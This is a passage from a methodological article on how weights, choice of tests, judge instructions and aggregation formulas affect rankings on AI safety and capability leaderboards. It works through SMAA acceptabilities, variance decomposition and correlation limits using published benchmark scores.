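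Sampling error also makes the ranking of two models uncertain over a range of weights around the point where their scores cross. With the other two weights kept equal, the scores of GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 cross at a harmlessness weight of 0.344. Under the assumptions above, the gap between them is smaller than two standard errors for any harmlessness weight from about 0.26 to 0.47, so the scores clearly separate the two models only outside that range.

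This covers only the error from using a limited set of prompts. Deniz and colleagues ran each prompt once per model, with settings that remove most of the randomness from the answers. A user whose settings allow more variation would see some different results.

### Drawing scores and weights together

SMAA can account for sampling error in the scores as well as uncertainty about the weights. Lahdelma and Salminen's version replaces each uncertain score with a probability distribution. Before each draw of weights, the analyst draws each model's score on each criterion from a distribution around the published score. The rest of the simulation stays the same.

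In the worked example, allowing for errors in the scores changes the average first-rank acceptabilities by less than one percentage point, because errors that favour a model roughly cancel those that count against it. This small change could make the results look more precise than they are. For any single draw of the scores, Claude Haiku 4.5's acceptability is typically about eight points above or below the 40.9 percent calculated from the published scores, while its lead over GPT-5 mini is only five points. The analyst can show this variation by drawing many weight vectors for each set of scores and reporting how much the acceptabilities differ between sets.

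#### The confidence factor

Once the scores have distributions, the analyst can calculate the confidence factor. R Documentation's *SMAA confidence factors*, which describes a function in the free R package, defines it as a model's first-rank acceptability at its own central weights. If cᵢ is the central weight vector of model i, then

CFᵢ = P(Sᵢ > Sₖ for every other model k, at weights cᵢ)

where the probability comes from the error in the scores. The weights stay fixed.

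With the errors estimated above, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all have confidence factors above 99 percent. Qwen3.5-27B's is only about 70 percent. At its central weights, which put 0.88 on harmlessness, it leads Claude Haiku 4.5 by 0.33 points with a standard error of about 0.65. Someone with those priorities should run more jailbreak tests before choosing between the two.

A model can have a high confidence factor and still have an insecure place in the published ranking. GPT-5 mini is almost certain to come first at its own central weights, which favour honesty, but at equal weights its chance of ranking above Claude Haiku 4.5 is only slightly above 50%. The evaluator should therefore also calculate each model's chance of coming first at the weights the leaderboard uses.

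### The choice of test

Using more prompts reduces sampling error but doesn't show whether the evaluator picked the right test. The worked example uses Jailbreak Robustness to measure harmlessness. The alternative, Safety Alignment, mostly tests responses to harmful or sensitive prompts rather than to elaborate attacks. The next table, calculated from the published scores, shows what happens to some of the 15 leading models when Safety Alignment replaces Jailbreak Robustness and the weights stay equal.

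| Model | Rank with Jailbreak Robustness | Rank with Safety Alignment | Combined score with Safety Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 1 | 90.1 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 2 | 89.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1 | 3 | 89.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13 | 4 | 87.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 5 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 3 | 12 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | 13 | 78.9 |

Kendall's tau between the two rankings of all 15 models is 0.16, so they barely agree. Changing the weights affects the ranking much less. If the evaluator keeps Jailbreak Robustness but gives any one of the three criteria half the weight and the other two a quarter each, tau between the resulting ranking and the equal-weight ranking is between 0.77 and 0.79.

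The new test also changes which priorities favour each model. These are the first-rank acceptabilities of the four models in the worked example, with weights drawn uniformly.

| Harmlessness test | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak Robustness | 40.9% | 35.7% | 20.8% | 2.6% |
| Safety Alignment | 6.2% | 32.1% | 61.7% | 0% |

A ranking that holds for all weights may still change if the evaluator uses a different test. GPT-5 mini dominates Gemma4-31B on the original three criteria, but Gemma4-31B scores higher on Safety Alignment (97.4 versus 95.6). When that test is used, Gemma4-31B ranks higher under some weights.

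The same problem occurs inside Safety Alignment, which averages nine tests. Qwen3.5-27B scores at least 98.8 on seven of them but 42.2 and 31.4 on the other two, which use OpenAI's moderation system and Perspective API, a toxicity detector. Without those two tests, its average would be 99.5, the highest of the four models instead of the lowest. To decide whether to keep the two tests, an evaluator would have to read the answers and judge whether the low scores reflect real harm.

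When two harmlessness tests disagree, an evaluator can include both and decide how much weight each gets. Suppose harmlessness keeps a third of the total weight, divided between the jailbreak test and Safety Alignment. GPT-5 mini then leads the 15 models until Safety Alignment has 83 percent of that third, and Gemini 3 Flash leads beyond that point. The exception is when nearly all of the third is on jailbreaks, where GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are nearly tied. With an even split, GPT-5 mini leads Claude Haiku 4.5 by 1.3 points, about ten times its original lead. Including both tests works only if the evaluator would defend each as a measure of harmlessness, because adding a poor test would make the score worse.

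### The judge

Many safety tests use a language model as a judge to decide whether a response is harmful. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) studied how much the judge's instructions matter. Zhang collected six models' responses to 400 requests from HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts, and had Claude Sonnet 4-6 judge them under 12 sets of instructions with the same definition of harm. Some sets told the judge to check each claim separately, others told it to assess the whole response, and half gave it the role of an expert.

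The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent, depending on the judge's instructions. Most of this variation came from small differences in wording. Instructions with the same structure and judge role still gave results up to 20.1 points apart. Results varied most for copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the test. The judge found no harmful answers to harassment requests under any wording.

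The rankings were more stable, with an average tau of 0.89 between pairs of instructions. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe model under all 12 sets of instructions. Most reversals were between models in the middle of the table, such as GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4-6. The order of those two changed between at least two sets in 84 percent of the samples that Zhang drew from the 400 requests. When Zhang also used three different judge models, average tau fell to 0.74. Zhang gave each judge only some of the instructions, so this second experiment can't fully separate the effect of the judge from that of the wording. Neither experiment shows which instructions are most accurate, because Zhang had no human ratings to compare them with.

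The combined ranking can change even when the harmlessness ranking doesn't, because it also depends on the size of the gaps between models. GPT-4.1 was safer than DeepSeek V3 under every set of instructions, but the gap ranged from 10.1 to 32.3 points. If DeepSeek V3 were 10 points more helpful, GPT-4.1 would need a harmlessness weight above 0.50 to rank first under the instructions that produced the smallest gap, but only above 0.24 under those that produced the largest. For an evaluator whose harmlessness weight falls between those values, the choice of instructions would determine which model ranks first.

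*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* separated the effect of the scoring method from that of the prompts more systematically. Khan and Hadfield-Menell took the prompts and scoring methods of five harm benchmarks and tried all 25 combinations on 13 open models. The median standard deviation in a model's unsafe rate was 15.5 percentage points when only the scoring method changed, compared with 9.9 when only the prompts changed. The scoring method had the larger effect for eight of the 13 models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive because their sample is small.

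Here, too, the middle of the ranking was the least stable. Gemma-2-9B-IT always ranked among the three safest models, while a model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine positions. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud, with an average rank correlation of 0.84, but much less so on privacy, where the correlation was 0.29. A harmlessness score that includes many privacy prompts may therefore depend heavily on which benchmark they come from.

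Deniz and colleagues checked their judge by rescoring the full set of tests with a second judge, Gemma3-27B. The two sets of service scores had a correlation of 0.985. This suggests that large differences between models would hold up under either judge, but it can't confirm the order of models with very close scores. If the scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, for example, the two judges would still typically disagree by about 2.6 points on a single score, while the top two models are 0.13 points apart in the combined score.

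### The formula

The weighted sum is also a choice. Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Libra-Leaderboard*, combined capability and safety by measuring how far each model falls short of a perfect score on both. For two scores x and y between 0 and 1, their formula is

1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²) / 2)

Squaring the shortfalls penalizes one large weakness more than two moderate ones. A model with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 has the same plain average as one with 0.7 on both, but this formula gives it 0.64 and the balanced model 0.70. Li and colleagues chose the formula for this reason. They also considered the root mean square of the two scores, which doesn't encourage balance and would give the uneven model the higher score here, at 0.73.

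For three criteria, the formula adds the third squared shortfall and divides the sum by 3. The next table applies it to the worked example, on a scale from 0 to 100. The distance is the square root of the undivided sum of squared shortfalls.

| Model | Equal-weight sum | Distance from a perfect score | Score under the distance formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.3 | 22.4 | 87.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.2 | 26.2 | 84.9 |
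| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.5 | 34.8 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 83.5 | 35.1 | 79.8 |

If the evaluator squares each shortfall before weighting it, GPT-5 mini's lead over Claude Haiku 4.5 grows from 0.13 to 2.2 points and becomes much less sensitive to the weights. The harmlessness weight at which the two models tie rises from 0.344 to 0.596. Claude Haiku 4.5 has only 1.5 points left to gain on harmlessness, so its strength there earns little extra credit, while its larger shortfalls on the other two criteria count heavily.

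The distance formula implicitly gives more weight to tests on which models fall far short of a perfect score. No model in the example scores above 83.9 on honesty, so every model has a large shortfall there. Honesty accounts for more than half of the squared distance for both GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, even though the nominal weights are equal. The formula is suitable only if a perfect score is a sensible target on every test. Otherwise, a difficult test gains influence just because it is difficult.

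Changing the formula can also rank a model first when no weights in a weighted sum would, so searching all possible weights would miss this effect. Suppose one model scores 100 and 40 on two criteria, a second scores 40 and 100, and a third scores 65 on both. The third model always loses under the weighted sum, because at least one of the others scores 70 or more at any weights. With the distance formula and equal weights, it wins by 65 to 58.

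### Splitting the variance of a rank

The evaluator can vary several choices at once and calculate how much each contributes to the changes in a model's rank. *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment of composite indicators* (Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola, 2005) proposed this kind of analysis for country rankings. *Ratings and Rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) describes the approach as carrying every source of uncertainty through to the final result.

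Let R be a model's rank and X one of the evaluator's choices. The first-order effect of X is

Var(E[R | X]) / Var(R)

To calculate it, the analyst fixes X at each of its options in turn, averages the rank over all the other choices, and measures how much those averages differ. The total effect also counts the cases in which X matters only in combination with another choice:

E[Var(R | all choices except X)] / Var(R)

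For example, suppose the evaluator is undecided between the two harmlessness tests and between two sets of weights. One set puts half the weight on helpfulness and the other puts half on harmlessness, with a quarter on each remaining criterion. The table gives the four models' ranks, calculated from the published scores.

| Test | Criterion with half the weight | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3.5-27B |
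|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak Robustness | Helpfulness | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Jailbreak Robustness | Harmlessness | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Safety Alignment | Helpfulness | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Safety Alignment | Harmlessness | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Gemini 3 Flash's four ranks have a variance of 1.69. Its average rank is 3.5 with Jailbreak Robustness and 1 with Safety Alignment. Those two averages have a variance of 1.56, so the test has a first-order effect of 93 percent. The weights have a first-order effect of 4 percent. The remaining 4 percent comes from the interaction between the test and the weights, because the weights change this model's rank only when the evaluator uses Jailbreak Robustness. (The shares add up to 101 because of rounding.) The total effects are 96 percent for the test and 7 percent for the weights.

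The variance splits differently for each model. For GPT-5 mini, the test, the weights and their combination each account for a third of it. A single figure for the whole leaderboard would hide these differences, so the evaluator should report the split at least for the models near the top.

The result also depends on which options the evaluator includes. A wider range of weights would increase the share due to the weights, and a third harmlessness test could raise or lower the share due to the test. The analyst must also decide how plausible each option is. Sampling theory gives the likely size of the error in a score, but no similar theory gives the probability that Safety Alignment is the right measure of harmlessness.

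Paruolo and colleagues used a related measure to estimate how much each indicator actually influences a combined score. In most of the cases they examined, no set of non-negative weights could give the indicators the influence the developers intended, because the indicators were correlated. Correlations may also matter for safety scores. Across the *aiXamine* models, Over Refusal and Jailbreak Robustness have a correlation of −0.39, so models that score higher on one tend to score lower on the other, and the two partly cancel in the total.

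### When testing the weights is not enough

An evaluator can compare these choices by converting each into an equivalent change of weight. Moving one percentage point of weight from helpfulness to harmlessness changes the gap between GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 0.139 points. One standard error, about 0.6 points, therefore equals the effect of moving four to five percentage points of weight. Replacing Jailbreak Robustness with Safety Alignment increases GPT-5 mini's lead by 2.3 points, as much as moving 16.5 percentage points of weight from harmlessness to helpfulness.

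Reporting only a test of the weights understates the evaluator's influence when another defensible choice has a larger effect than the whole range of weights under consideration. For this pair, the choice of harmlessness test matters more than three times as much as the weights if an evaluator would accept weight changes of up to five percentage points.

The evaluator's other choices can also strengthen a lead. Both the distance formula and the switch to Safety Alignment put GPT-5 mini further ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5, so the order of those two is less doubtful than the weight test alone suggests. But the switch also puts Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o above both of them, and the weight test doesn't show this. With Jailbreak Robustness as the measure of harmlessness, GPT-4o can't come first at any weights.

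## What benchmarks found when they changed their weights

Several benchmark teams have recalculated their model rankings with different weights. Some found that the order hardly changed, while another found that the leader could change in most draws of the weights. The results depend partly on how much each team changed the weights and how close the leading models' scores were.

### Six kinds of user

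Deniz and colleagues reranked the 15 leading models on *aiXamine* under six weight profiles. One profile weights all services equally, and each of the others gives more weight to the services that matter most to a particular kind of user.

| Profile | Services it favours | First | Second | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | None | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash | 1.2 |
| Healthcare | Hallucination, privacy, safety | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 mini | 0.4 |
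| Code assistant | Code security, adversarial and jailbreak robustness | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Customer chatbot | Fairness, over-refusal, robustness to unfamiliar text | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 mini | 1.4 |
| Content moderator | Safety, jailbreak robustness, over-refusal | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 |
| Research | Privacy, fairness, factual accuracy | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Flash | 2.1 |

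Four different models come first, depending on the profile. GPT-5 mini leads under three profiles and never falls below third, so it is a safe choice for an evaluator who doesn't know the user. GPT-4o, by contrast, comes first for research, helped by the best privacy score of any model (91.1), but 14th for code assistants, where its jailbreak score of 51.4 counts for more. On average, a model's best and worst ranks are 6.2 places apart.

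Kendall's tau between pairs of profiles averages 0.455. When there are no ties, the share of model pairs that change order is (1 − τ) / 2, so on average about 27 percent of the 105 pairs reverse when one profile replaces another.

Deniz and colleagues describe what each profile favours but don't publish the weights, which they call one reasonable choice among others. A reader could estimate the nine weights in each profile, because its 15 published scores give 15 equations.

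### Ten thousand random weightings

Deniz and colleagues also drew 10,000 weight vectors uniformly to check that these results didn't come from their choice of profiles. Eight models came first at least once. One of the top four at equal weights (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma4-31B and Claude Haiku 4.5) came first in 82 percent of draws. On average, between three and four of the equal-weight top five stayed in the top five.

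Tau averaged 0.775 between the equal-weight order and the random orders and 0.455 between the profiles, but these figures aren't directly comparable. The first covers all the evaluated models, including many pairs in which a strong model beats a very weak one under almost any weights, while the second covers only the 15 strongest. The random orders were also compared with the equal-weight order, which is at the centre of the weight space, and the profiles were compared with each other. The lower figure is more relevant to someone choosing among the leading models.

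Neither test is very informative about the balance between safety and helpfulness. Over Refusal is the only one of the nine services that measures anything like helpfulness, and its weight averages 11 percent under uniform draws. Based on the published scores, Gemini 3 Flash overtakes GPT-5 mini when Over Refusal's weight reaches 25.3 percent and the other eight services share the rest equally. Many evaluators would give helpfulness at least a quarter of the weight, but only about one uniform draw in ten gives Over Refusal that much.

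### Six capability tests and 4,576 models

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) reports a similar test on a much larger set of models, the 4,576 that Hugging Face scored for its Open LLM Leaderboard v2. The leaderboard uses six tests of instruction following, reasoning, mathematics, science and general knowledge. None of them measures safety, but the leaderboard combines scores in the same way.

They drew 10,000 weight vectors from symmetric Dirichlet distributions at different concentrations and counted how often the leader differed from the leader under equal weights. The middle column, calculated from the distributions, is the average amount of weight that a draw moves between tests, starting from equal weights.

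| Concentration | Average weight moved | Draws with a different leader |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 points | 12% |
| 5 | 16 points | 19% |
| 1 (uniform) | 33 points | 38% |
| 0.1 | 67 points | 63% |

The leader changes more often as the weights move farther. A report that gives only one of these rows could make the same leaderboard look fairly stable or very fragile. For uniform draws over n criteria, the average weight moved is

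(1 − 1/n)ⁿ

This is 30 percentage points for three criteria, 33 for six and 35 for nine. Few evaluators who had thought about their weights would believe they were off by a third of the total, so uniform draws are a severe test of a published set of weights. They are more suitable when nobody has argued for particular weights.

When the weights were drawn uniformly at random, 23 different models ranked first at least once. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st on the mathematics test, so a user who cared mainly about mathematics would have had hundreds of better choices.

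#### A high tau with a new leader

Sha and Zhao also removed one test at a time. When they removed MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the new ranking had a tau of 0.946 with the full ranking. Nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, but the leader fell to fourth.

That fall reverses only three of about 10.5 million pairs of models, so it barely changes tau. Most of tau's drop from 1 to 0.946 came from lower in the ranking, where 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. A reader who wants the best model should therefore check the top places separately.

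Sha and Zhao conclude that the choice of tests affects the ranking more than the weights do. They base this on the rankings from every possible set of four of the six tests, whose tau with the full ranking ranged from 0.764 to 0.943. But removing a test from a plain average also changes the weights, because it sets that test's weight to zero and raises the others equally. Removing two of six tests moves 33 percentage points of weight, about as much as drawing the weights uniformly at random does on average. Sha and Zhao also measured the effect of removing tests mainly by tau, and that of reweighting by how often the leader changed, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

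Replacing a test, as in the earlier swap from Jailbreak Robustness to Safety Alignment, is different from changing the weights, because no weights on the old tests can reproduce the result.

### A leader that almost no weights can unseat

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) ranked language models that act as safety judges. Each judge read a record of an AI agent's actions and a written policy, and decided whether the agent had behaved safely. Weng, Feng and Xie then changed the policy and checked whether the verdicts changed when they should.

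The combined score uses three measures of failure. The first is how much more often the judge's verdict changes when a policy is reworded without changing its meaning than it does between identical runs. The second is the share of verdict changes that go the wrong way when the policy becomes more lenient. The third is the share of all verdict changes that are unjustified because the case was clear and the new wording meant the same as the old. Lower figures are better.

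| Judge | Extra changes after rewording | Changes in the wrong direction | Changes without a good excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1% | 0.8% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 0% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 0% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6% to 26.6% | 0% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 31% |

The range for Gemini 3 Flash depends on how the evaluator counts answers that the software couldn't read. GPT-5.6 Sol's measured rate of extra changes was slightly negative, and the combined score treats it as zero.

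The published weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Weng and colleagues drew 2,000 other sets uniformly for the first four judges, and GPT-5.4-mini came first in "essentially every draw". It has the lowest figure on two of the three measures, though they say it is lowest on all three. On the remaining measure, one of its 123 verdict changes went the wrong way, while the other three judges had none. Claude Haiku 4.5 would come first if that measure had nearly all the weight. Based on the published figures, the region in which any of the three overtakes GPT-5.4-mini is about 1.4 percent of the weight space. When Weng and colleagues later repeated the experiment, GPT-5.4-mini made no changes in the wrong direction and dominated the other three.

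The weight test did not include GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model. It would have come first under about 13 percent of the weights, because it does better than GPT-5.4-mini on two of the three measures. The reported stability therefore applies only to the four judges tested.

It also applies to only one policy. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate of extra verdict changes among the four under that policy, but the highest, at 6.1 percent, under a second policy with a different structure.

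### Checks with only a few alternatives

Some benchmarks try a few other weightings instead of sampling thousands. This can be enough if the scores rule out most changes in ranking. *StoreBench* reports that its ranking of agents that run an online store is stable under alternative weights, and its published averages show why. The table omits the continuity criterion, which has a weight of 0.1, because every entry scored 1.000 on it.

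| Entry | Business (weight 0.7) | Reliability (weight 0.2) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.599 | 0.944 | 0.708 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.614 | 0.852 | 0.700 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.573 | 0.834 | 0.668 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.520 | 0.822 | 0.629 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.465 | 0.805 | 0.587 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.440 | 0.719 | 0.552 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.398 | 0.799 | 0.538 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.226 | 0.644 | 0.387 |

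Each of the top four models scores at least as high as the next on every component, so no weights can reverse their order. Only one pair among the seven models can change places. GPT-5.6 Sol overtakes Gemini 3.8 Flash if the reliability weight rises from 0.2 to 0.31 and the business weight falls by the same amount, and it ranks higher under 66 percent of weights drawn uniformly at random.

The human experts' lead over the models is more sensitive to the weights. The experts outscore the best model by 0.008, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores slightly higher than they do on the business component. If the reliability weight fell to about 0.13 and the business weight rose by the same amount, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would tie with them.

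Suppose an evaluator checked this ranking with two mild alternatives, one with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the other with 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The seven models would keep the same order under both, so the evaluator could report a tau of 1. That figure would not show that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol swap places when reliability gets slightly more weight than in the first alternative. It would also exclude the human experts, who lose their lead under the second. A few mild alternatives are weak evidence that a ranking is stable unless the evaluator also checks how close the scores came to crossing.

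#### Weights on tasks and on criteria

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 100 tasks that junior investment bankers do, such as building a spreadsheet to value a company. Bankers wrote an average of 150 pass-or-fail criteria for each task and weighted each one 1, 3, 5 or 10 by importance. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at about 58 percent.

The overall score counts every task equally, so kinds of work with more tasks get more weight. Client materials, valuation and financial modelling make up 94 of the 100 tasks. A calculation from the scores for these three shows that GPT-5.4 leads under 97.5 percent of weightings drawn uniformly at random. Claude Opus 4.6 scores higher on client materials (60.3 to 58.8), but GPT-5.4 leads by 7.6 points on valuation and 8.5 on modelling. Client materials would need about 84 percent of the weight to put Claude Opus 4.6 first.

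Third place is less certain, because Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Claude Opus 4.6 by only 0.4 points overall. If valuation and modelling count equally, Claude Opus 4.6 moves ahead once client materials have 35 percent of the weight, up from 29 percent in the current mix.

Changing the weights on the criteria could have a larger effect. Lau and colleagues sorted the criteria into six categories. Claude Opus 4.6 leads in client readiness and in risk and compliance, and GPT-5.4 leads in three others. The two models are close on technical correctness, which the bankers wanted to count most.

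Bankers compared 30 pairs of outputs from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 without knowing which model had produced which file. When they preferred one output for accuracy, it came from the model with the higher overall score in 83 percent of pairs. For formatting, the figure was 52 percent, close to chance. A bank that plans to check the numbers itself and mainly wants attractive slides would learn little from the overall score about which of these two models to use, and might want different weights.

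### Why some rankings are stable

Whether one model stays ahead of another depends on the gaps between their scores. Let m be the average gap over all n criteria, which is the lead at equal weights, and let s be the standard deviation of the gaps from one criterion to the next. If an evaluator draws weights from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with concentration α, the lead still averages m, and its standard deviation is

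s / √(nα + 1)

A lead is secure when m is large compared with this figure. The next table applies the formula to GPT-5 mini and four rivals on the nine *aiXamine* services. All figures are calculated from the scores Deniz and colleagues published. The last column is the exact share for uniform weights.

| Rival | Lead at equal weights (m) | Spread of the gaps (s) | Standard deviation of the lead | GPT-5 mini ahead |
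|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.2 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 | 15.1 | 4.8 | 81% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 3.2 | 8.6 | 2.7 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 2.3 | Over 99.9% |

GPT-4o trails GPT-5 mini by more than GPT-oss-120B (an open-weight model from OpenAI) does, but it overtakes GPT-5 mini more often when the weights change. It scores 21.7 points higher than GPT-5 mini on privacy and 38.8 points lower on jailbreaks, so moving weight between those two services greatly changes the gap between the two models. Grok 4 is barely better than GPT-5 mini on anything, so almost no weights can make up for its deficits elsewhere.

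The formula also shows that, with nine criteria, raising the concentration from 1 to 10, which keeps the weights closer to equal, divides the standard deviation of the lead by three. For GPT-5 mini's lead of 1.2 points over Gemini 3 Flash, the standard deviation falls from 2.5 to 0.8 points, which is less than the lead itself. The ranking of these two models is therefore fragile if any weights are allowed, but fairly secure if the evaluator has good reasons to stay near equal weights.

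Correlated criteria make s smaller, because a model that is ahead on one is usually ahead on the others by a similar amount. The tests in the Open LLM Leaderboard are highly correlated. For example, MMLU-Pro and the reasoning test BBH have a rank correlation of 0.96. Sha and Zhao summarise the overlap across all six tests with an "effective dimensionality". They find the share of the variation in scores that lies along each of six independent directions, add up the squares of those shares, and divide 1 by the total. The result can range from 1, if all six tests measure the same thing, to 6, if they are unrelated and vary equally. For the leaderboard, it is 1.7.

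The leaderboard's top model changed in 38 percent of uniform draws, even though its tests overlap so much. This is probably because the leaderboard has thousands of models, including many variants of the same few. Correlated tests make it hard for a weak model to overtake a strong one, but they don't separate models that are almost equal, so the leader is more likely to lose first place when it has more close rivals.

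### How well one score can follow two criteria

Some criteria conflict, as Over Refusal and Jailbreak Robustness do. Sha and Zhao give a limit on how well a combined score can represent both. If the two criteria have correlation r across the models, the best possible score has a correlation with each of them of

√((1 + r) / 2)

Any other score has a lower correlation with at least one of the two criteria. The limit follows from treating a correlation as the cosine of an angle. If each criterion is standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the models' scores on each can be represented as an arrow. The angle θ between the two arrows satisfies cos θ = r, where r is the correlation between the criteria. A combined score is a third arrow. Its angles to the first two add up to at least θ, so at least one is θ/2 or more. The lower of the two correlations therefore can't exceed cos(θ/2),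 which equals √((1 + r) / 2). The score reaches this limit when its arrow lies halfway between the other two.

Equal weights on the standardised criteria give the halfway point. The covariance of their sum with each criterion is 1 + r, and the variance of the sum is 2 + 2r, so the correlation is (1 + r) / √(2 + 2r). This simplifies to √((1 + r) / 2), the same limit. The argument about angles applies to any third list of scores, so a more complicated formula or extra criteria can't exceed the limit either.

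Across all the *aiXamine* models, Over Refusal and Jailbreak Robustness have a correlation of −0.39. A combined score that correlates equally with both can therefore have a correlation of at most √(0.61 / 2), or 0.55, with each, which accounts for only about 30 percent of the variance in each. The published 95 percent interval for the correlation between the two criteria, from −0.54 to −0.20, gives limits from 0.48 to 0.63.

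The conflict is sharper among the 20 models with the highest overall scores, where the correlation calculated from the published table is −0.66, which lowers the limit to 0.41. This is partly a result of selection. A model that is weak on one service needs to be strong on others to reach the top 20, and this creates trade-offs that are less visible in the full set.

A plain average of the two percentages falls well short of the limit for helpfulness. The jailbreak scores of these 20 models are about 2.4 times as spread out as their Over Refusal scores, so they largely determine the average. It has a correlation of 0.92 with Jailbreak Robustness and −0.31 with Over Refusal. Among these models, those with higher combined scores therefore tend to refuse more harmless requests, even though helpfulness has half the weight. For the combined score to correlate equally with both scores, helpfulness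 would need a weight of about 0.71 and harmlessness 0.29.

The limit for capability tests can also depend on which models are included. Among 188 better-known models, Sha and Zhao found a rank correlation of −0.64 between a mathematics test and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, which gives a limit of 0.42. Across all 4,576 models, the correlation is about +0.5 and the limit rises to 0.87. Sha and Zhao attribute the change in sign largely to the mix of model sizes, since larger models tend to do better on both tests. These limits are approximate because the proof is for ordinary correlations and the figures are rank correlations.

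A combined score can still be useful when the limit is low. Someone who would accept a few more refusals to get fewer successful jailbreaks wants a score that reflects that tradeoff, even though its ranking won't match the ranking on either criterion. A user who cares about only one criterion is better served by its separate score, because when the two conflict this strongly, no choice of weights can make one ranking a good guide to both.

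## Reporting how much of the ranking the evaluator decided

If a leaderboard shows only combined scores, readers can't tell which parts of the ranking come from the test results and which from the weights. A few extra figures can show this, and most are easy to compute once the evaluator has the criterion scores.

### What to publish

The table lists what an evaluator should publish, with entries for the three-criterion worked example. The figures cover the 15 leading models in Deniz and colleagues' paper and are calculated from its published scores.

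| What to publish | In the worked example |
|---|---|
| Every model's score on every criterion | 45 scores, three for each model |
| The weights, with their source, date and reasons | One third each, as an illustration |
| The crossing weights nearest the published ones | Claude Haiku 4.5 takes first place if harmlessness rises to 0.344, helpfulness falls to 0.317 or honesty falls to 0.303 |
| Rank acceptabilities, with the weight distribution named | First place under uniform weights: Claude Haiku 4.5 40.9%, GPT-5 mini 35.7%, Gemini 3 Flash 20.8%, Qwen3.5-27B 2.6% |
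| A range of ranks for each model | GPT-5 mini 1 to 6, Claude Haiku 4.5 1 to 9, Gemini 3 Flash 1 to 12 |
| The share of pairs that no weights can reverse | 20 of 105 |

The criterion scores matter most, because a reader who has them can calculate the last four rows for any weights. They should have enough decimal places to show small differences between models. Rounding every score to one decimal can change the gap between two combined scores by up to 0.1 points, and GPT-5 mini leads Claude Haiku 4.5 by only 0.13.

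Readers can't recalculate everything from average scores. *StoreBench* gives its combined scores under two alternative sets of weights but not its pass rates, because it had calibrated the pass thresholds for the original weights. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for tools that trace software failures to their causes, recommends releasing the output for every test case and printing the spread of each lead beside its average. In the audit, leads larger than their spread across subsystems held on every subsystem, while most smaller leads reversed on at least one. GPT-5 mini's lead over Claude Haiku 4.5 has a standard deviation of about 6 points across the three criteria, roughly 45 times the average lead.

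*ReproScore* (2026), which scores the reproducibility of research software, is a good example of how to handle the weights. It keeps them in a named, versioned file that other institutions can cite or replace. When someone revises the weights, ReproScore can recompute old scores from stored records, and the version history shows what changed.

### The share of settled pairs

The share of model pairs settled by dominance is a simple headline measure of how much of the ranking comes from the scores alone. An evaluator can calculate it without choosing a weight distribution.

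On the example's three criteria, dominance determines the order of 20 of the 105 pairs, or 19 percent. The order of the other 85 depends on the weights. None of the 20 pairs consists of two of the four models that can rank first, so the measure describes the ranking as a whole but gives little information about which model ranks first.

The share also tends to fall as criteria are added, because a model then has to match another on more of them to dominate it. With all nine *aiXamine* services as criteria, neither model dominates the other in any of the 105 pairs. The share is therefore unsuitable for comparing leaderboards with different numbers of criteria.

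A pair counts as unsettled even if its order reverses only at extreme weights. Grok 4 scores 0.4 points higher than GPT-5 mini on helpfulness and at least 17 points lower on the other two criteria. Grok 4 ranks higher only when helpfulness has at least about 98 percent of the weight, which is a poor reason to call their order uncertain.

The evaluator should therefore also report the share of model pairs whose order holds under at least 95 percent of plausible weights. If the weights are uniformly distributed, 40 of the 105 pairs (38 percent) meet this threshold. The evaluator should name the distribution used, since more pairs would meet the threshold under a narrower range of weights.

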